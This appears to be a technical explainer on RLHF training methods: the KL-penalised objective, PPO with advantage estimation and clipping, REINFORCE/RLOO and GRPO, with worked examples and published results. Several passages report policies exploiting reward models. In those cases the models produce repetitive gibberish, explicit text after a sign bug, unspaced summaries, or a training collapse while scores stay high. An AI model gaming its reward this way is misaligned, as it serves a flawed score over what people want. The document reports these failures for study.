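*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior distribution with evidence to give a posterior distribution. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, π* is the distribution of the reference policy's texts given that they are inoffensive.

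Generating responses from the reference policy and keeping each with probability exp(r) would produce such a distribution without any training. A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. In the three-response example, we therefore first subtract 2 from every reward, which doesn't change the optimum. The filter then keeps 14% of the As, 37% of the Bs and all of the Cs. Out of 1,000 responses, 68 As, 110 Bs and 200 Cs remain. These make up 18%, 29% and 53% of the responses kept, the same proportions as before.

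Training reaches for the same target by a different route. For a single prompt, substituting the formula for π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first part does not depend on the policy, so maximising the regularised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this as an alternative proof that π* is the optimum. Statisticians call the general approach variational inference, which approximates a posterior one can't compute by choosing the closest distribution one can represent. Korbak and colleagues argue that this view separates two ways to fail. The target may be wrong because the reward does not capture what people want, or the target may be right but training may not reach it.

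Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, while a method that minimises KL(π*‖π) without reinforcement learning does about as well as the usual one. This is a good argument for treating π* as the goal, but a less convincing one for treating reward as evidence, because a Bradley-Terry score is not the log probability of any event. A β of 0.02 also raises exp(r) to the 50th power, as if 50 independent observations had each given the same evidence.

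In the Bayesian reading, β sets the size of the update, and a strong penalty keeps it modest, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little help in choosing settings like β. The view also doesn't explain the observation that average reward during training rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

The second reading treats π* as a compromise between two sets of preferences. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) describe it as logarithmic opinion pooling, which merges probability distributions by multiplying them together, each raised to a power that serves as its weight. One distribution is the reference policy, with a weight of 1, and the other gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), with a weight of 1/β. For the three responses, the second distribution is 0.09,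 0.24 and 0.67. Multiplying these by the reference policy's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, as before.

When the two distributions are pooled by multiplication, a response with zero probability under either one has zero probability in the result. An ordinary weighted average would still give it some probability if the other distribution did. At β = 0.02, a usual setting, the reward-based distribution has 50 times the weight of the reference policy. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO pools the two distributions differently.

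### Why stay close to the reference policy?

Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model. They argue that a full distribution has advantages, such as letting developers measure the model's uncertainty, even for translation or summarisation, where a single best answer might be enough.

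Real reward models make the problem worse, because their scores are less reliable away from their training data. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that an unregularised policy may drift from the supervised model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and trained a model to maximise the sentiment classifier's score, it continued several unrelated story passages with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced gibberish, so keeping the policy varied was not enough without also keeping it close to natural language.

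The penalty also helped define those style tasks. The labellers judged only how positive or descriptive a passage was, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

Closeness to the reference policy preserves fluency but doesn't make the content good. A coding error in the same project reversed the sign of the reward but left the incentive to write natural language intact. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. A later section discusses the separate question of whether the penalty can stop a policy from exploiting a reward model.

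### InstructGPT's pretraining term

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made InstructGPT worse than the original GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. To counter this, they added a third term to the objective:

γ × E[log π(z)], with z drawn from GPT-3's pretraining text

This is the ordinary pretraining goal of predicting text, with a weight γ of 27.8. Training mixed in eight pretraining examples for every episode. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tests.

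| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Raising β, which might seem a simpler remedy, did not fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tested values up to 2, 100 times the usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-3 itself as the reference policy. Reward also fell sharply.

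A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the training prompts, which were mostly customer requests. Because one network handles everything, training on these prompts can also change the model's behaviour on other kinds of text, and the penalty does not directly prevent this. The pretraining term acts on the other text directly, but it does not replace the penalty. Even with the extra term, labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

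The extra term doubled the training time but hardly changed how often labellers preferred the model's responses. It also slightly reduced the gain from fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The largest model gave truthful and informative answers 75% of the time without the term and 69% with it, compared with 25% for GPT-3.

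## How does PPO optimise the regularised reward?

Nobody can compute the optimal policy π* for real text, so training approaches it in small steps, using responses that the policy generates along the way. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a method for choosing those steps. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed it at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). According to Liu, Shi and Sun, it became the dominant method in early large-scale RLHF because it could use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifted.

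### The plain policy gradient

PPO belongs to a family called policy gradient methods. These use samples to estimate how a small change in the policy's parameters would change the average reward. For a single prompt, the regularised average reward is J = Σ π(y) R(y), where R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Differentiating with respect to the parameters gives

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) − β Σ π(y) ∇log π(y)

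The term with β in front vanishes. Since π(y) ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), it is just the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always 1. Applying the same identity to the other term turns it into an average over the policy's own responses:

∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π

With the REINFORCE estimator, we sample a response, score it, and raise its log-probability in proportion to the score. This doesn't require the derivative of the reward model.

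The estimate is right on average but very noisy. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per response, a logit, and gets the probabilities by exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The true gradient for C's logit is 0.26. An estimate from one sample is 0 if the sample is A, −0.2 if B and 1.6 if C, so its variance is 0.46.

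Subtracting a baseline, b, from every reward reduces this noise. With the average reward of 0.7 as the baseline, the three possible estimates become 0.14, −0.06 and 1.04. They still average 0.26, but their variance is only 0.16. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the average unchanged, because E[b ∇log π(y)] is b times the gradient of the total probability of all responses, which is always 1, so the term is zero.

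A baseline also keeps the arbitrary zero point of reward model scores from affecting the variance. If every score were 10 points higher, the variance would be about 22 without a baseline, but would stay at 0.16 with the average reward as the baseline.

### Crediting individual tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training can give each token its own weight. PPO treats the prompt and the text so far as a state, s_t, and the next token as an action. Each token earns a reward

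R_t = −β log(π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t))

and the last token also earns the reward model's score, r(x, y). The token rewards add up to R(x, y), so splitting the reward this way leaves the objective unchanged.

The ideal weight for a token is close to its advantage, which is the expected reward after choosing the token in a given state, minus the expected reward from that state before the choice. A positive advantage means the token was better than the policy's usual choice in that state. The true advantage is unknown, so PPO estimates it with a value network, V (also called a critic), which predicts the remaining reward from each state.

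Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, showed how to turn these predictions into advantages. The method first measures how much the outlook improved at each token:

δ_t = R_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

It then adds up the improvements from that token onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, at every step:

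A_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …

The general formula also includes a discount, which RLHF normally sets to 1.

Suppose a response has four tokens, the reward model gives it a score of 1, and β is 0.1. The table uses λ = 0.95, and the value after the last token is zero because no more reward can follow.

| Token | Log-ratio to π_ref | Reward R_t | Value V(s_t) | δ_t | Advantage A_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
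| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The advantages are easiest to calculate backwards. The last one is 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19, the one before it is 0.07 + 0.95 × 0.19 = 0.25, and so on. All four are positive because the response's total reward was 0.95, while the value network predicted 0.5 at the start. PPO will therefore make every token in the response more likely, including the third, which had the largest penalty.

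λ determines how much PPO relies on the value network. At λ = 1, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the value network's prediction, which gives 0.45, 0.37, 0.26 and 0.19 in the example. These estimates are unbiased even if the value network is inaccurate, but they are noisy because they depend on all the tokens sampled later. At λ = 0, the advantage is δ_t, which is much less noisy but biased when the value network is wrong. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias the more dangerous problem, because more samples reduce noise but can't correct bias.

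The value network learns by minimising a squared error, which *GRPO-λ* (2025) writes as

L_V = (V(s_t) − (V_old(s_t) + A_t))²

V_old is the prediction made before the update, and the target stays fixed during the update. In the example, the targets are 0.91, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.99.

### Reusing responses, with clipping

Generating text is slow, so it makes sense to take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. The policy gradient formula assumes that the responses come from the current policy, though, and after one step they come from a slightly older one, π_old. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by a probability ratio:

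ρ_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

Before the first step every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the same as the plain policy gradient. But if training keeps maximising ρ_t A_t on the same data, nothing stops it from pushing the ratios much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues therefore maximise a clipped version:

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. The usual ε is 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

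| Advantage | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1.3 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 | None |
| 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 | Raises the token's probability |
| −0.41 | 1.3 | −0.53 | −0.49 | −0.53 | Lowers the token's probability |
| −0.41 | 0.7 | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.33 | None |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its probability has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back. Because all tokens share the same network, updates for other tokens can move a clipped token's probability further, so clipping does not strictly limit how far it changes.

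Clipping keeps the policy close to π_old, whereas the KL penalty keeps it close to π_ref, which stays the same throughout training. PPO replaces π_old after every batch, so clipping does not limit how far the policy can move over many batches.

Clipping greatly improved PPO's performance on seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on the size of the update. These policies started from random parameters, whereas RLHF starts with a language model that can already write.

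### One iteration, step by step

A full iteration uses all four networks:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The program records the probability of each token, which will serve as π_old.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The reference policy supplies its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the value network predicts the reward to come at each token.
3. The program combines these into token rewards, then works backwards through each response to calculate the advantages and the value network's targets.
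4. The program splits the batch into minibatches. For each one, it recalculates the policy's probabilities and the value network's predictions, then takes a gradient step that raises the clipped objective and lowers the value loss.
5. After one or more passes through the batch, the program discards the responses, and the updated policy writes new ones.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, or 500 iterations. They split each batch into eight minibatches and made one pass over it, for about 4,000 updates. Each of the 31,000 prompts was used about eight times. They set the clipping parameter ε to 0.2.

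The value network started as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model, whatever the size of the policy. The smallest policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, was therefore trained using a value network and a reward model that were each more than four times its size. The policies started as GPT-3 models fine-tuned for two passes over the example responses. Mixing 10% pretraining data into this fine-tuning helped the later PPO training.

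### What PPO did for InstructGPT

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the far larger GPT-3 even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples of following instructions. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% with GPT-3 given the worked examples.

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for some of this gain. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73% of the time, which is a fairer measure of what reward modelling and PPO added.

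The test prompts came from customers whose data was not in the training set. Most of those customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested prompts that people had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had supplied it.

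InstructGPT models also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. When asked to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. They did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and they still sometimes accepted false premises or gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

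### Details that decide whether PPO works

PPO's formulas leave many practical choices open, and some of them can make a training run fail. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and listed more than 20 of these choices.

Dropout, a common technique, switches off random parts of a network during training, so calculating the probability of the same token twice gives two different answers. PPO's probability ratios then differ from 1 before any update, and the estimate of the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off.

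The end of the response also needs special care, because a reward model is trained to score only the token that marks the end of a text, and its output at any other position is meaningless. Huang and colleagues therefore gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that reached the 53-token limit without an end token. They also warn against the common practice of using the end token to pad short texts to a standard length. Supervised training ignores padding, so the model would never learn to stop.

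Implementations also whiten the advantages, which means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If a batch contained only the four-token response above, its advantages would become about 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. PPO would then make the last two tokens less likely, even though the response did better than expected. Real batches contain thousands of tokens from hundreds of responses, so whitening mostly compares responses with one another. Some implementations can optionally whiten the rewards too. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the summaries became shorter and won less often, but it made little difference among summaries of similar length.

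| Setting | Value in the summarisation rebuild |
|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 |
| Batch size | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 |
| β | 0.05 |
| λ | 0.95 |
| ε | 0.2 |
| Weight on the value loss | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 |

With these settings, GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO's summaries were longer than the supervised model's, which could have influenced the judge, but they also did better when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. Two runs with the smallest model reached a higher regularised reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20% of the time, and some of the text had no spaces between words. PPO did increase the regularised reward in those runs, but the reward model was giving high scores to bad summaries.

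Later work has concentrated on the value network, which is standardly initialised as a copy of the reward model. However, the reward model is not trained to score unfinished text. In one example from Huang and colleagues, its output was between about −7 and −4 for most of the response, then 0.65 at the end marker. A value network that starts with such outputs will give misleading advantages until training corrects them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that the value network's initialisation made little difference to whether PPO converged, but that training it before the policy made PPO more stable.

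These problems get worse with longer responses. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failure on tasks that require long written reasoning to bias in the value network's starting point and decay of the reward signal. The decay can be seen in the advantage formula. With λ = 0.95, the last token's δ counts for 86% of its full size at the first token of a four-token response, but only 0.6% in a response of 100 tokens. In longer responses, early tokens get almost no learning signal from the final score unless the value network passes the information back accurately.

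That paper addressed this by training the value network in advance and using separate values of λ for the policy and the value network. These changes greatly improved on standard PPO in mathematics, programming and science questions. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopted advance training and λ = 1 for the value network's targets, but found that the value network still didn't learn well enough. It proposed a value network that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. It is unclear how much of this applies to RLHF on ordinary requests, where responses are usually shorter and a reward model supplies the score.

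### Accurate scores can give a weak gradient

Even with a good implementation, PPO depends on differences between the scores of responses that the policy is likely to give. Suppose a reward model scores the three responses 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and gives −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes. Although the reward model ranks everything correctly and uses a wide range of scores, the gradient for C's logit is 0.0026, a hundredth of what it was with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Even the exact optimum at β = 0.1 would hardly differ from the reference policy, with C's probability rising only from 0.20 to 0.23.

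*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training. Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. This bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. It holds because low variance makes the gradient small and also prevents it from growing quickly during training.

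Accuracy and variance are independent, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. Training is fast in the second case because the reward model scores a single good response much higher than everything else. This is an extreme case, and they don't suggest that accuracy is useless. An inaccurate reward model is easier to exploit during a long training run.

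They tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and an existing reward model that stood in for human judgement. They trained five reward models on the existing model's labels, and made a sixth by compressing its scores without changing their order. This sixth model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11. One of the trained models had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly. The policy improved significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with this less accurate one.

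After one pass over the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, whereas accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. The exact numbers mean little because they come from only a few reward models, one of them artificial. The negative correlation is partly due to including a model designed to be accurate and slow.

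Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the policy. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with excellent benchmark scores produced poor policies when their base model differed from the policy's. High variance alone was not enough. The least accurate of Razin and colleagues' four models had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its score the most, but this did not translate into a higher true reward.

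The main experiments used a simpler method than PPO, without the whitening that scales small advantages up to unit variance. Whitening could offset a weak signal, but it would amplify the noise by the same factor.

### Does RLHF need PPO?

When RLHF begins, a language model is already good at its task, and it receives a reward only at the end of each response. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that PPO's machinery is mostly unnecessary under these conditions. After supervised fine-tuning, the model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so the noise that PPO was designed to reduce is less of a problem. It also argues that there is no need to estimate the value of partial responses, since they aren't scored. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case, adding that PPO doesn't take advantage of how fast responses are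 to generate or of the fact that each token changes the text in a completely predictable way.

The alternative is to treat the whole response as one action and go back to REINFORCE. A simple baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training. A better one, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples k responses to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

weight of response i = R_i − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

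If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 1, their weights are 0, −1.33, 1.33 and 0. Leaving each response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient stays unbiased. GRPO, covered in the next section, uses a similar baseline.

Ahmadian and colleagues first tested individual components of PPO. Reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, which suggests that the harm from the value network's bias outweighed the benefit of its noise reduction. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it improved the results slightly. They then compared complete methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each policy's response to the one in the dataset.

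| Method | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

PPO came last every time, but the largest gap probably reflects a bad PPO run. With Llama, PPO's dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, and replies that short are unlikely to satisfy a judge. On summaries, PPO was only three points behind REINFORCE with an average baseline. Huang and colleagues reached nearly 80% on the same dataset with PPO and a base model of the same size, but they used a different judge, so the two figures are hard to compare. The experiments are good evidence that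 simpler methods are enough for this kind of task, but weaker evidence that well-tuned PPO is worse, particularly because no humans judged the outputs.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared methods for training models to answer questions by searching. REINFORCE was the most accurate overall, and it and PPO trained stably, while GRPO often collapsed. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that PPO generally leads when batches are small. With larger batches, GRPO often overtakes versions of PPO with a low λ and matches versions that rely only lightly on the value network, because larger batches average out the noise but not the value network's bias. A developer who can use large batches therefore has less reason to train a value network.

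Memory use has probably influenced the choice between PPO and methods without a value network as much as accuracy has. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes the dominance of methods without a value network partly to the memory that a full-sized one requires. It also notes that developers still choose between the approaches by rules of thumb because they lack systematic comparisons across tasks and model sizes.

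## How does GRPO work without a value network?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps most of PPO, including the clipping, the frozen reward model and the frozen reference policy, but it replaces the value network that PPO trains to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt from the policy and compares each response's reward with the group's average to measure whether it did better than expected.

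### Why drop the value network?

The value network is usually about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of extra memory and computation. It is also hard to train accurately, because PPO needs a prediction at every token but the reward model scores only the finished response. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, gives both reasons for removing the value network. The supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, adds that prediction becomes harder as reasoning gets longer. A model that reasons at length may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response.

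*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* found that the misleading values a value network inherits from a reward model can also push the policy in a consistent direction. The earliest tokens get the lowest values, so the predicted value rises as the response gets longer, whatever its quality. PPO treats each rise as an improvement, and early tokens get the most false credit. In the experiments, responses became much shorter and maths scores fell, even though the reward depended only on the final answer and was unlikely to favour any particular length.

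### One update, step by step

1. The policy writes G responses to one prompt, and the program records their token probabilities, as in PPO.
2. The reward model scores every response, giving rewards r_1 to r_G.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Every token in response i receives the same advantage, A_i.
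5. The policy takes one or more gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3. Their mean is 2, and the average squared distance from it is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |
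| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.41 |

GRPO makes every token of the fourth response more likely and every token of the first less likely. The middle two responses affect the update only through the penalty. This calculation divides the sum of squares by G, as does the survey *RLHF* (2025). Dividing by G − 1, the other common convention, gives advantages of ±1.22.

Subtracting the group mean removes the average level of a prompt's scores, which comparisons between responses don't determine anyway. Shao and colleagues similarly say that GRPO suits the comparative nature of reward models. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences between scores, so rewards of 1.9, 2, 2 and 2.1 produce the same advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 3. The next section examines the consequences.

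The full objective that GRPO maximises is

J_GRPO = E[(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t {min(ρ_(i,t) A_i, clip(ρ_(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β k_(i,t)}]

The expectation is over prompts and groups of responses drawn from π_old. T_i is the number of tokens in response i, and ρ_(i,t) is PPO's probability ratio for token t of that response. With ε = 0.2, a token in the fourth response contributes at most 1.2 × 1.41 = 1.70 to the first term.

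### The penalty in the loss

PPO subtracts the divergence penalty from the reward, so the penalty feeds into the advantages. GRPO puts it directly into the loss, which keeps the group calculation simple. The term k_(i,t) estimates KL(π‖π_ref) at one token:

k = u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref(y_t | s_t) / π(y_t | s_t)

The middle term, −log u, is the log-ratio that PPO uses. The rest, u − 1, averages to zero over tokens drawn from π, because the average of π_ref/π under π is the sum of π_ref's probabilities, which is 1. Adding it leaves the average unchanged but prevents negative values. In the four-token example from the previous section, the first token had a log-ratio of 0.2 and the second −0.1. PPO penalises the first and gives the second a small bonus. GRPO penalises both, because k is 0.019 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

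The DeepSeek-R1 supplement argues that PPO's divergence penalty may discourage long responses because it is summed over all their tokens. GRPO as Shao and colleagues defined it instead averages the penalty over the tokens of each response. A policy can also move far from its reference over thousands of training steps, so when training R1, DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest policy. This let R1 move further from its starting model.

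### DeepSeekMath

Shao and colleagues developed GRPO to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics. They started with a version that had been through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and took about 144,000 questions from that data, all related to two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They set β to 0.04 and sampled 64 responses to each question from the policy. One pass over the questions would take 9.2 million responses, 36 times as many as InstructGPT's whole PPO run.

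| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

Scores on the two Chinese tests improved even though the GRPO questions did not target them. Clipping did not affect any of these results. Training updated the policy only once per batch of responses, so every probability ratio was still 1 when the program calculated the gradient.

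In *DeepSeekMath*, the rewards came from a learned reward model trained on automatic checks of whether answers were correct. The paper therefore shows that GRPO can work with a learned reward model, but it does not test the method on human preferences.

Shao and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and found that training raised the accuracy of the majority answer, but not the chance that at least one answer was right. They concluded that GRPO had made correct responses more likely without giving the model new fundamental abilities. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula for the optimal policy, which only reweights responses that the reference policy already gives.

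They also tried running GRPO iteratively. After each round, they used the current policy's responses to build new training data for the reward model, mixed in 10% of the earlier data, and continued training the reward model. They then made the current policy the new reference policy and ran GRPO again. Two rounds improved results significantly, especially the first. With human preferences, this would be iterated RLHF, but here a program could label the new responses, so fresh data was easy to get.

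### GRPO still needs a source of scores

GRPO removes the value network, but it still needs something to score the responses before it can calculate a group's mean reward. Several papers mistakenly say that it removes the reward model. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) describes it as "eliminating the need for reward model training", and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents it as a method that requires no estimated reward model.

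The confusion probably comes from GRPO's best-known uses, in mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. No program can check whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. If the only evidence is a set of recorded comparisons, developers need a reward model to turn them into scores for new responses.

For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running GRPO with a generative reward model that compared each of the policy's responses with an "anchor" response to the same prompt. Such models can favour whichever response comes first. The developers kept the order of policy response and anchor the same for all comparisons on a given prompt, so that the bias affected the whole group equally and cancelled out when GRPO subtracted the group's mean reward.

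They also compared ways of turning judgements into rewards. When the judge scored responses one at a time, the scores in a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Using the judge's numerical confidence in its preference gave nearly the maximum reward for marginal differences or none at all. Plain verdicts worked better than either. The finished model's predicted win rate against a rival, GLM 5.2, was 56.5%, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. An earlier version of the recipe had peaked and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, so replacing the value network did not remove that danger.

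### Memory, samples and credit

| | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in training | Policy and value network | Policy |
| Frozen networks | Reward model and reference policy | Reward model and reference policy |
| Responses per prompt | One is enough | At least two, often 4 to 64 |
| Advantages | A separate one for each token | One for the whole response |
| Divergence penalty | In the reward | In the loss |

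Dropping the value network saves more than a quarter of the memory, because a network in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. With the Adam optimiser and standard mixed-precision training, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes for weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen parameter needs about 2. If every network has 7 billion parameters, PPO's four networks need about 252 gigabytes and GRPO's three need about 140. Both methods need additional memory to generate text.

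GRPO doesn't need a value network, but it has to sample more responses per prompt. A single response has no others to be compared with. A group of two gives little information because, if the rewards differ, the better response gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however large or small the gap.

Sampling several responses per prompt may help even when a value network is available. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a heavily modified version of PPO on mathematics with 8,192 responses per batch. The model scored 60 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) when each batch had 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, and 55 when it had one response to each of 8,192 prompts. They attribute the difference to the contrast between good and bad responses to the same question.

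*REINFORCE++* (2025) found that sampling a group of responses per prompt made almost no difference with a preference reward. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a Bradley-Terry reward model. GRPO with four responses per prompt scored 46.8, while a method that sampled one response per prompt and normalised advantages over the whole batch scored 46.7. GRPO's reward rose quickly, but so did its divergence from the reference policy. One possible reason for the contrast with *VAPO* is that *VAPO* used checkable answers, which are either right or wrong. The policy learns little from a single wrong answer to a hard question, but it can learn what to imitate from a group that contains a correct one.

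The other drawback is that GRPO assigns credit less precisely than PPO. Suppose a summary has nine accurate sentences and one that invents a fact, and it scores below its group's average. GRPO makes all ten sentences less likely. The accurate sentences will also appear in better summaries, where GRPO makes them more likely, so the misplaced penalty averages out, but only over many samples. PPO can direct the penalty mainly at the invented fact if the value network's prediction drops at that point. Yue and colleagues argue that this lets PPO reach higher performance on complex reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin a long solution.

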